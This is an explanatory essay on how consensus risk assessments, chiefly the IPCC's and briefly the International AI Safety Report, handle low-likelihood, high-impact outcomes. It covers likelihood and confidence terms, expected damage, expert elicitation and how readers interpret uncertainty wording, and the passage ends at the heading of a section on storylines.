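# How consensus risk assessments handle unlikely but very severe outcomes

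## Consensus assessments and the problem of rare, severe outcomes

A consensus assessment is a report in which a panel of experts states what the research literature on a subject supports as a whole, usually to inform government decisions. The panel members review published research without running new experiments, judge how good the evidence is, state the conclusions they can support, and indicate how sure they are. The best-known producer of such reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which issued its first in 1990. A much newer example is the International AI Safety Report, which covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems such as language models that can do many kinds of task.

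Consensus risk assessments have to deal with outcomes that would be disastrous but are improbable or of unknown probability. Experts agree most easily about the middle of the range of possible outcomes, where most of the data lie. They have less evidence about the extremes and disagree more about them, so a panel that collects what everyone accepts will tend to say less about the extremes, even though these may be what a government most needs to hear about.

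### How the two bodies work

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments elect its scientific leadership. Its work runs in cycles of five to seven years, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history mostly by researchers who have served as IPCC authors. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate, Working Group II the impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Each group produces a long report and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three groups' work. The fourth, fifth and sixth assessments are called AR4 (2007), AR5 (2013–14) and AR6 (2021–23). For AR7, now in preparation, the IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries in August 2025.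 In November, governments had still not agreed on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

The IPCC (2013) sets out its assessment process in written procedures. Participants at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the member governments decide on it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The leadership of each working group selects authors from these nominees and others, aiming for a spread of views, disciplines and regions. The authors then synthesise the existing literature. Outside experts review the first draft, and both governments and experts review the second.

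Endorsement is the last step, and it differs between the chapters and the summary. Government delegates must agree on the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to check that every change still fits the science (IPCC, 2024). The chapters need only "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having argued over each sentence. A passage about an unlikely catastrophe can therefore stand in a chapter on its authors' responsibility, but to reach the summary it has to get through a meeting where any delegation may object. This matters because the summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products, and their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and press coverage, as *The Politics of Approval* describes.

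The International AI Safety Report gives governments a much smaller role. It goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists the members of an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies). The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps this arrangement and states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content. Senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also commented on the draft, and the writers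 took up comments where they saw fit.

According to its disclaimer, the AI report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even of any individual writer, so "consensus" describes it a little loosely. It shares the IPCC's method, in which a broad team summarises existing research under wide review. Because no government approves the text, its writers can presumably include a contested danger more easily than the drafters of an IPCC summary can, though the wording lacks government endorsement as a result.

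### What "consensus" can mean

The meaning of "consensus" is unclear even within the IPCC. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, found that participants and observers understood it either as the lowest common denominator that the vast majority of scientists would accept or as the full range of expert opinion, including controversies. The difference matters greatly for severe outcomes, because a report limited to the lowest common denominator would omit a danger that a third of competent experts take seriously, while a report on the full range should discuss it at least briefly.

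The IPCC's formal rules favour reporting the full range of views. Its procedures require authors to identify disparate views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. In *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the IPCC (2013) also commits to making every effort to agree and, when agreement fails, to explaining differing views and recording them on request. De Pryck and Hulme note that, in practice, hardly anyone uses the option of a formal minority report on a summary.

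Defenders of consensus hold that a panel has authority because its members have reconciled their views under common rules of evidence, and that open disagreement would suggest they had not tried hard enough. Critics answer that requiring consensus pushes experts to agree too early, and that a visible minority view can make readers trust the process more. The IPCC's own advisers have conceded part of this criticism. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, which makes their uncertainty ranges too narrow. Ranges that are too narrow leave out unlikely, extreme outcomes. The note suggests that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

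### Risk, expected damage and deep uncertainty

In the narrow sense, risk is a number: the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. A 1% chance of losing £1,000 is a risk of £10. Where several outcomes are possible, adding up the products gives the expected damage:

expected damage = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₙDₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, D₁ is the damage it would cause, and so on for the other outcomes. The sum is the average loss if the same gamble were repeated many times. A tail outcome is one at the far end of the probability distribution, where the probability is low or unknown. The tail outcomes that matter here are also very harmful, and AR6 calls them "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes".

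The IPCC also uses a broader notion of risk. It acknowledges that its working groups had used the word inconsistently, and Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) prepared guidance, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, to make their usage consistent. AR6 defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", and adds that people value different things in those systems. Probability times consequence remains a special case for when both are well known, but the broader definition also covers dangers that nobody can quantify.

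The IPCC's glossary calls this situation deep uncertainty. It arises when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Each gap affects a different part of the formula. Without an agreed model, the list of outcomes may be incomplete. If the probabilities are in dispute, the p's are missing. If people disagree about how to compare, say, a lost harvest with a lost species, the D's have no common unit.

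### The two scales

The IPCC uses two separate vocabularies to express how sure it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues defined the current versions for AR5. AR6 kept them, as Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science. One of these vocabularies, the likelihood scale, ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
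|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms, for use where appropriate.

The categories overlap, so an event with a probability of half a percent is unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely. The terms also apply to ranges. A "likely range" for future warming has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, which leaves up to about one chance in three that the value falls outside it. In AR6, figures in square brackets normally give the "very likely" range, a 90% interval.

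The confidence scale has five levels (very low, low, medium, high, very high) and rates how well founded a finding is. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and use both grades to choose a confidence level. Confidence is different from probability, since one can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The IPCC separated the two only later, and its guidance for the 2001 report still equated "very low confidence" with a probability of 0 to 5%.

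Under the rules for using the scales, authors should attach a likelihood to an outcome only if their confidence in the estimate is high or very high, so a disaster of unknown probability should get no likelihood term. When scientists barely understand the processes behind a quantity, authors should not assign even a confidence level, and should describe the evidence and the agreement instead. They should include low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and should explain why they include them.

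Risk depends on consequence as well as probability, so in the same guidance Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on the tails of the distribution, quantitatively where possible and qualitatively where not.

### A small example

Suppose a panel assesses what a hazard could cost a country over the next fifty years and sees only three possible outcomes. The figures here are invented.

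| Outcome | Probability | Loss (billions) | Probability × loss (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Serious | 38% | 10 | 3.8 |
| Catastrophic | 2% | 500 | 10.0 |
| Expected damage | | | 15.0 |

The panel reports a likely range of 2 to 10 billion. The range is correct and even cautious, because it holds 98% of the probability and the panel could have called it very likely. But it omits the catastrophic outcome, which accounts for 10 of the 15 billion of expected damage, so the expected damage is above the top of the range. A finance minister who read only the summary and prepared for the worst figure in it would set aside 10 billion, which is less than the expected damage and a fiftieth of the catastrophic loss.

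Printing the expected damage next to the range works if the panel really knows that the catastrophe has a 2% probability. But some members might put it at 0.2% and others at 5%, with the probability of the mild outcome adjusted to match. Expected damage would then be about 6 billion or about 30 billion, while the likely range would be 2 to 10 billion in both cases. "Very unlikely" would accurately describe the catastrophe at 0.2%, 2% or 5%. The summary would therefore not show the disagreement that matters most for the minister's decision. Printing 15 billion as the expected damage would also hide that disagreement, because it would suggest a precision that the panel does not have.

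### Two opposite errors

A panel can leave out a serious danger, or it can give a speculative one more authority than the evidence supports. Critics have accused the IPCC of something close to the first error, saying it pays too much attention to average estimates and too little to the tails. The second error misleads readers because they trust an assessment's authors to have sifted the literature, and they extend that trust to any guess the assessment includes. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* notes both that political actors play up uncertainty to delay action and that scientists who claim to know more than they do damage public trust.

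Statisticians call these false negatives and false positives, and with given evidence a panel can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Mastrandrea and colleagues alert authors to this trade-off without telling them how to make it. A high bar for inclusion, which can look like scientific caution, guards only against false alarms. Which error is worse depends on how much harm each would do, and the evidence alone cannot settle that. Policymakers face a version of the same choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

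An assessment panel faces the trade-off at several stages. It first has to choose which severe outcomes to cover. It must then state how likely each one is, or say that nobody can tell, and describe how it might unfold in enough detail for someone to plan around it. The panel or its readers then have to weigh a small or unknown probability against the size of the stakes. Once the text is finished, it is worth checking how much space the worst outcomes received, especially in the summary, which is the part that reaches ministers.

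## Choosing which severe outcomes to cover

Member governments decide the outline of an IPCC report, but the outline is mostly chapter headings, so the authors have to choose which dangers to cover under each one. They can easily justify including a severe outcome that they expect to happen. Severe outcomes that they cannot call likely are harder to decide on, and the IPCC took about thirty years to define a category for them.

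### From "surprises" to a glossary entry

Hansen, van der Wel and colleagues (2026), in *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences*, trace the subject back to the first assessment in 1990, when the IPCC wrote of "surprises", abrupt change and irreversibility in a warming climate. The evidence then came from past climates and theoretical models. By 2007 the subject had reached the Summaries for Policymakers, and a box on abrupt changes in AR4 listed six systems: plant cover on land, Arctic sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, glaciers and ice caps, the large-scale regimes of the atmosphere and ocean, and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which carries heat northward in the Atlantic. Such a list shows what worried the authors, but it gives no rule for deciding whether to add another system.

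AR6 came closer to a rule for which outcomes to cover. The IPCC adopted a single framework of climate risk for that report, and as part of it Working Group I, which assesses the physical science, paid more attention to "low-likelihood, high-impact" events. It evidently did so because a physical-science report meant to support risk assessment has to cover outcomes outside the likely range.

The AR6 glossary defines low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known (as in the context of deep uncertainty)" and whose impacts on society and ecosystems could be high. According to the glossary, the IPCC considers them when the consequences would be very large, because they may then be "material risks" even if a milder outcome is more likely.

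The draft glossary used the word "events", which a correction to the IPCC's *Annex VII* changed to "outcomes". The IPCC (2021) made a similar correction to a figure caption that had referred to "low-likelihood scenarios". The distinction is useful because a severe outcome need not be a single event. For example, the climate may turn out to be unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide, which would be very harmful but would not happen on a particular day.

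### Two cases under one label

The "or" in the definition joins two situations. Scientists may have a probability distribution they trust and see that an outcome lies far out in it, or they may have no such distribution. For instance, the Amazon rainforest might die back on a large scale, but specialists cannot say how likely that is, when it would happen or how much of the forest it would affect. Such a dieback would fit the definition whether its probability was 1% or 40%. Yet the phrase "such low-likelihood outcomes", used later in the glossary entry, refers to everything in the category, including outcomes whose likelihood is not well known.

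A figure in the first chapter of AR6's physical-science report illustrates the category with equilibrium climate sensitivity, a case where the probability is known. This sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed there. The curve on the left of the figure shows a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Values outside the very likely range count as low-likelihood and have a combined probability of at most 10%. If the two ends were equally probable, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C would be at most 5%.

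The rest of the figure concerns harm. For each of several emissions scenarios, the IPCC shows three paths of global temperature from 2020 to 2090: the 95th percentile of projected warming (labelled high sensitivity), the median (mid-range) and the 5th percentile (low). Colours along each path show how much climate change adds to the risk to unique and threatened systems and to the risk from an uneven distribution of impacts. The colours depend on the temperature reached in each year, whereas in the IPCC's other diagrams of this type they usually depend on a level of warming to which the world is already committed. Readers can therefore compare the same emissions under a more and a less sensitive climate and see how much earlier the risk rises in the more sensitive one.

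A sensitivity below 2°C is as much a low-likelihood outcome as one above 5°C, and only the figure's coloured paths show why the high end deserves more attention. But the worst path uses the 95th percentile of warming, which is the upper edge of the very likely range, so it stops about where the low-likelihood region begins. The IPCC also notes that the illustration leaves out differences in how vulnerable societies would be under each scenario. The method also needs a curve to start from, and nobody has one for the Amazon.

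### The proposal to drop "low likelihood"

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, and the IPCC co-sponsored a workshop in Paris from 26 to 28 November 2025, just before the first meeting of AR7 authors. The organisers asked whether problems had emerged since AR6 with four glossary definitions, including this one. Three groups discussed the same definitions in separate rooms, at tables of four or five people who began by silently writing down their reactions. This helps guard against premature agreement, much like the private estimates that Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend.

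Participants agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it to be low. Hansen and colleagues record that participants considered the likelihood generally unknown. One group suggested "plausible" as a more neutral word. The drafting team decided that "plausible" was weaker in English than in other languages, and chose "potential" because the new term was not supposed to imply any probability. The full term, "High Impact Potential" events, refers to events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. The WCRP used a blunter phrase, "high-impact unknown-likelihood" outcomes, in the draft of its own assessment of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of a system changes in a self-reinforcing way that is abrupt or hard to reverse.

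None of this is IPCC policy. According to the disclaimer in the proceedings, the views are solely those of the participants, co-sponsorship does not imply endorsement, and the IPCC did not review the text. The co-chairs of Working Group I attached a pre-production version of the proceedings to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026), a progress report for the panel's March session. The final version keeps "High Impact Potential" as a recommendation for AR7's authors to consider. It also gives the title of the AR7 chapter on the subject, which still includes "low-likelihood high impact events".

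Besides changing the name, the proposed definition would change which outcomes qualify. It covers only events whose probability is not well known, so on a literal reading it would exclude a climate sensitivity above 5°C, because the IPCC has assessed its probability. AR7 would then have to create a second category for such cases or treat them as ordinary tails of a distribution. The new wording is also stricter about harm. AR6 included outcomes whose impacts "could be high", while the workshop wanted "some certainty" that they would be. A danger whose probability and effects are both poorly known would qualify under AR6's wording but perhaps not under the workshop's.

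Participants did not settle how large the affected area must be, leaving "regional to global" and "large" as alternatives. They wanted to exclude local events so that the category would not overlap with ordinary weather extremes. This makes chapters easier to plan, but it could exclude the destruction of an entire small country. Michael Taylor, who spoke at the workshop about small islands, described rising seas and stronger hurricanes as existential threats to them. The participants specified that "events" include slow changes such as sea-level rise. Mark Howden, a vice-chair of Working Group II, had reported that sea-level rise is among the biggest concerns in the Southwest Pacific, but that because it is gradual, people there don't see it as a tipping point or a high-impact event.

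### Grounds for letting an outcome in

A panel needs more than a definition based on probability and impact to decide whether an outcome is credible enough to cover. It also needs some evidence that the outcome could happen. It might look for a known mechanism, a precedent or a model that produces the outcome, or it might include anything it cannot rule out. Each of these tests gives the wrong answer in some cases if the panel relies on it alone.

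Abrupt thaw of permafrost, ground that normally stays frozen all year, has an established mechanism. As the ground thaws, organic matter in it decomposes and releases greenhouse gases, which cause further warming and more thaw. The effects could also be severe, because Arctic and boreal permafrost contains almost twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, a finding in which the IPCC has medium confidence. But a panel that required an established mechanism would have to leave out dieback of the Amazon. Workshop participants listed the process that would trigger tipping in tropical ecosystems as an open question. They also heard that the evidence for future tipping in the tropics is strongest in Amazonia, where the forest's carbon uptake and mix of vegetation have shifted as climate extremes and other disturbances increased. Those changes are worth considering even though scientists disagree about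 the trigger.

A collapse of the AMOC meets the criterion of precedent. Sediment cores from the North Atlantic contain layers of coarse debris that floating ice carried out to sea and dropped. These layers coincide with cold periods, and the pattern of climate change at those times largely fits a slowdown or near-collapse of the AMOC, according to the IPCC's *Glossary*. The known collapses happened during ice ages or as they ended, so they prove that the circulation can fail, but not that it would in an already warm climate. Specialists dispute whether any past period is a true analogue for the present, partly because human activity is changing the climate at unprecedented speed. Some ice basins in East Antarctica may tip because of that speed, as they cannot adjust quickly enough to the warming. Slower warming in the past might have left no trace of this kind of collapse, in which case a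 panel that required a precedent would wrongly omit it.

One reason to cover the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents south of Greenland, is that models project episodes of rapid cooling there when the deep mixing of the water breaks down. The gyre can collapse while the AMOC continues, though researchers have studied this possibility much less than an AMOC collapse. A panel that covered only the outcomes models produce would miss abrupt permafrost thaw, because the large simulations known as Earth system models either omit the process or represent it poorly. When a model lacks the relevant physics, the absence of a disaster in its results is weak evidence that the disaster won't happen. In an earlier special report, the IPCC judged an AMOC collapse this century very unlikely, but with only medium confidence because of known biases in the models it relied on.

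Averaging across models can also hide a severe outcome that only one model produces. Suppose nine models show that a current weakens by 30% and a tenth shows that it stops. The average weakening is 37%, which matches none of the models. Workshop participants raised this problem because tipping may occur in a single model or a single run. Authors who use the model test therefore have to look at individual runs before concluding that the models do not produce an outcome.

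The most permissive test is to cover any outcome that scientists cannot rule out. A climate sensitivity above 5°C passes this test because the available evidence makes it improbable but does not exclude it. But the test favors outcomes that scientists have studied less, since these are harder to rule out. Tropical forests outside the Amazon, for example, appear to be more resilient, although scientists have fewer observations of them. A panel using this test would have to give the collapse of those forests the same standing as the collapse of the Amazon. The test also puts almost no limit on what the panel must cover, since few disasters are strictly impossible.

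The WCRP's draft assessment doesn't depend on one kind of evidence and classifies a large component of the Earth system as a tipping system if it shows at least one of several traits. These include self-amplifying feedback, abrupt change, irreversibility, a plausible route to severe harm, and deep uncertainty about the likelihood or size of the impacts. Read literally, the last trait means a system could qualify because scientists know little about it. The assessment reduces this problem by concentrating on the outcomes with the largest physical consequences and not attempting a complete inventory.

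A panel could state what evidence led it to include each outcome. If a report says that a collapse has happened in the past but that current models do not reproduce it, readers can judge for themselves how far to trust the models. They would have no reason to question the models if the report only called the collapse "low-likelihood".

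## Stating how likely severe outcomes are

A panel that covers a severe outcome has to state how probable the outcome is or explain why it can't. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is one of the easier cases because the IPCC has enough evidence to assign probabilities to it, but readers can still easily overlook the upper end of the range.

### What the climate sensitivity ranges leave outside

In AR6, Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, with a "likely" range and a "very likely" range around it. The definitions of those two terms determine how much probability can lie outside each range.

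| Range | Probability inside | Probability outside | Probability above the top, if both sides are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–4°C (likely) | at least 66% | up to 34% | up to 17%, about one in six |
| 2–5°C (very likely) | at least 90% | up to 10% | up to 5%, one in twenty |

The last column assumes an equal split, which the IPCC's terms do not guarantee. Taken alone, "likely" would be consistent with the whole 34% lying above 4°C. The ranges also extend further above the best estimate than below it. The very likely range ends 2°C above the best estimate but only 1°C below it, so the true value could be further from the estimate on the high side than on the low side.

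Someone who sees only the likely range misses a chance of perhaps one in six that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4°C. At a sensitivity of 5°C, the same emissions would eventually cause about two-thirds more warming than at 3°C. Someone who reads only the summary's headline statements sees even less. The relevant headline gives the best estimate of 3°C but no upper bound. It also states that the range is narrower than in AR5, which had a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate.

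The IPCC has high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range, 2°C, but only medium confidence in the upper end, 5°C. This is partly because the newest climate models give a wider range of sensitivities, with an average above 3°C. Allan and colleagues trace the higher values to clouds, which amplify warming about 20% more in these models than in the previous generation. The IPCC's range also draws on past climates, knowledge of physical processes and the warming observed so far, so the 5°C figure depends on the judgement that this evidence outweighs the most sensitive models.

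The 2010 rules by Mastrandrea and colleagues call for high confidence behind any stated likelihood. Applied strictly, they would have left the range without an upper end. AR6 gave 5°C anyway and labelled it "medium confidence", which was surely more useful to anyone planning for a hot outcome.

### Where the wording fails

For most severe outcomes, assessment authors have less evidence and rely more on the confidence scale. Readers can easily mistake low confidence for low probability. For example, AR6 has low confidence in the projected decrease of Antarctic sea ice. Anyone who concludes that a decrease is improbable would expect the ice to hold steady or grow, but the IPCC doesn't have high confidence in that either. Likelihood is different, because if an outcome is likely, its opposite is unlikely. A low-confidence finding is still the best statement current knowledge allows, as *The use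 of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains, and later discoveries could overturn it.

The confusion is understandable, since the IPCC tied confidence levels to numbers until the 2010 rules. The IPCC also uses confidence terms more often than it used to. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three special reports published after AR5, found that this increase had continued. It also notes criticism that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales remain unclear.

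Authors can make a similar mistake by choosing a middling probability when they don't know how likely an outcome is. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A panel that used the phrase for a collapse nobody understands would be claiming that the collapse has at least a one-in-three chance of happening.

"Cannot be ruled out" has the opposite problem, because it commits the panel to almost nothing. It belongs to neither scale, so one author might use it for a chance of one in three and another for one in a million. If the outcome would cost 500 billion, the expected damage is about 167 billion in the first case and half a million in the second.

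The official terms are more specific, but sometimes not specific enough. "Extremely unlikely" covers both a 1% and a 5% chance of an extreme rainstorm, and *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* points out that flood managers might respond very differently to the two.

A panel may also drop a tail because nobody can defend a number for it. But Mastrandrea and colleagues describe several kinds of statement that fall short of a full probability distribution:

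| What the authors can defend | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Little, because they barely understand the processes | The evidence and agreement, the governing factors and the key indicators |
| The direction of change | Confidence where possible, and how far they would expect the opposite change |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence where possible, and the assumptions behind the estimate |
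| A range | A likelihood or a confidence level, what sets the outer bounds and, if appropriate, the probability of values beyond them |
| The probability of an event | That probability, and ideally those of other outcomes, including the tails |
| A full distribution | A graph or percentiles, with the tails quantified as far as possible |

A rough estimate of a loss is worth publishing even if a panel knows only that it would run to hundreds of billions rather than tens. The IPCC has moved toward reporting less certain findings. Its 2012 special report on extreme events stressed that information about extremes matters even without high confidence, and AR5 then made far more lower-confidence statements than AR4 had.

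### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. Their 223 volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and 60% were students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from AR4, a few of which the researchers had altered. For each one, they gave the probability they thought the IPCC's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

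One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to each term, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one inside it. Combining the groups with and without numbers in the sentences gives these median estimates:

| Term | IPCC definition used | Words only in the sentence | Words and numbers |
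|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences contained no numbers, readers' median best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. One of the "very unlikely" sentences was about a large, abrupt change in the AMOC this century, so the confusion affected the kind of outcome for which the low-probability terms matter most. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly. Adding numbers to the sentences reduced the share of best estimates that contradicted the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%, which is still high.

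To balance the number of positive and negative terms, Budescu and colleagues reworded one test sentence to call heatwaves very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Double negatives like this may have confused people, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The volunteers' attitudes to climate change made no consistent difference either.

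A much larger study repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised it for an IPCC meeting on communication. One group had the table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in every sentence. The share of estimates that agreed with the IPCC's definitions rose from the first group to the second, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The gains were smaller for "unlikely" (37% to 43%) and "likely" (38% to 48%). According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

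In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They underestimated the probability of harms that the IPCC calls very likely, such as more frequent heatwaves, and overestimated the probability of those it calls very unlikely. Describing a rare catastrophe only in words may therefore make the public more worried than the assessment warrants. Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that readers interpret a term differently depending on how bad the consequences seem, so "unlikely" may suggest different probabilities for a poor harvest and a flooded city.

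These participants were members of the public, and officials who work with IPCC reports may do better. But people who have never seen the table also encounter the terms.

Budescu recommends that the IPCC always print a numerical range with each term and change the definitions to match how people naturally use the words. In British and Australian samples, about 40% of readings agreed with definitions derived from Americans' everyday usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But people use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does, so the new definition would be even less specific about the small probabilities of tail outcomes. Printing the numbers avoids this problem, especially if authors can narrow the range when their evidence allows. A flood manager would learn far more from "very unlikely (1–3%)" than from the term alone. The 2009 volunteers who saw narrower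 ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves.

### Asking experts for a probability

If a panel cannot estimate a probability from observations and models, it can use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining specialists' probability estimates. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest using it where appropriate. The best-known version is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Researchers have applied it to many subjects, including ice sheets.

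The organisers begin by writing questions that everyone will understand in the same way. A question about the AMOC, for example, should specify how much the current has to weaken and by what year. "A large abrupt transition" would be too vague because, as Budescu and colleagues point out, people may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt.

Each expert then privately answers a set of calibration questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers and the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile, so the true value should fall between the outer two 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5th percentile and about one above the 95th. An expert whose ranges miss eight of the 20 true values is badly overconfident.

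From these answers the organisers calculate how much weight each expert should get. The classical model multiplies a score for calibration by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can earn a large weight by giving enormous ranges that are bound to contain the truth. Experts with very poor calibration may get no weight at all. The organisers then pool the answers to the questions they actually care about, usually as a weighted average:

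pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

The weights and pooling method can greatly affect the estimated probability of an extreme outcome. Suppose three experts put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at 1%, 2% and 15% (invented figures).

| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 6% |
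| Average with no weight for the third expert and equal weights for the others | 1.5% |
| Average with 80% of the weight for the third expert and 10% for each of the others | 12.3% |
| Median | 2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.2% |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest, even though the experts' answers are the same throughout. On the IPCC's scale, 1.5% is "extremely unlikely", while 12.3% is too high for "very unlikely". The equal-weight average gives the dissenter's estimate a weight of one third, whereas the median would still be 2% if the dissenter had answered 90%. Performance weights can lower or raise the probability of the severe outcome, depending on how well the dissenter did on the calibration questions. If a panel publishes the individual answers beside the pooled one, readers can see how much the result depends on a single person.

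Performance weights are attractive because they reward demonstrated accuracy, whereas in an ordinary meeting the most senior or most insistent person may have more influence. But 20 questions are a weak test of the tails. If the true value exceeds an expert's 95th percentile 15% of the time, three times as often as it should, there is still roughly a one-in-six chance that this happens at most once in 20 questions, making the expert look well calibrated in the upper tail. The questions also have to concern things that someone has already measured, and skill at those may not carry over to a collapse with no modern precedent.

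Answering in private does not make the experts independent. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can become anchored on earlier values, and most climate specialists will know the range in the last IPCC report.

### The knowledge behind a probability

A reported probability of 5% does not show whether it came from three experts who disagree or from a century of river records. The expected damage is the same either way, but the experts' figure could change with the next study, so a planner relying on it might want to keep more options open. The IPCC's critics have objected that its reports do not make such differences clear enough.

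Aven and Renn (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties*, found that the treatment of risk in AR5 and the 2010 rules lacked a convincing conceptual foundation. They argued that the IPCC defined risk too narrowly, as a function of consequences and probability, and was imprecise about its concepts and methods. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* summarises their critique and Aven's later work. The criticisms are that the IPCC gives probabilities that its evidence does not support, makes too little use of imprecise probabilities (a range such as 1–10% rather than a single figure), and says too little about the scientific knowledge behind its low-confidence judgements.

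The 2010 rules require the chapter to include a "traceable account" of the evidence and how the authors judged it. Under the rules, a numerical range is preferable to a verbal term when there is enough information. But authors do not have to state the confidence level when it is high, so someone who reads only the summary, and not the traceable account in the chapter, may see a probability with no indication of what supports it.

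*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* points to AR6's broader definition of risk and its greater use of planning methods that don't require an agreed probability. These changes largely address the complaint about the definition, but they are less helpful to a reader who wants to know how well founded a particular 5% probability is. The short label "medium confidence" attached to the 5°C limit does give that information.

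### Writing a usable statement about a tail

A usable statement gives a bound or range for the probability of a precisely defined event. A panel that can't defend "2%" may be able to defend "below 10%" or "between 1% and 10%", and either is better than "cannot be ruled out". Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating both the chance of harm and the chance of avoiding it, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

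Sometimes a panel cannot defend any bound on the probability of an outcome. It can then rate the cause and the effect separately, as the 2010 rules recommend for findings that depend on other findings. For example, it might say that it cannot estimate the probability of a large-scale dieback of the Amazon rainforest but has high confidence in some of the damage that would follow. A single rating for both would hide what the panel knows about the damage.

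A panel should state the strength of the evidence in the same sentence as the probability, even when the evidence is strong, and should name what would change its estimate. For climate sensitivity, a panel that accepted the equal split could write, "The chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is at most about 5% (medium confidence). It would be higher if clouds amplify warming as strongly as they do in the most sensitive models." A government reading this would know to follow research on clouds before its next decision on sea defences.

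## Writing storylines for warming above the expected range

Governments can't prepare for unusually strong warming without some idea of what it would do to particular places, even if they know how likely it is. The IPCC lists "physical climate storylines" among the key new topics of AR6's physical-science report, which used them to map warming at and above the top of the very likely range.

### The proposals behind the method

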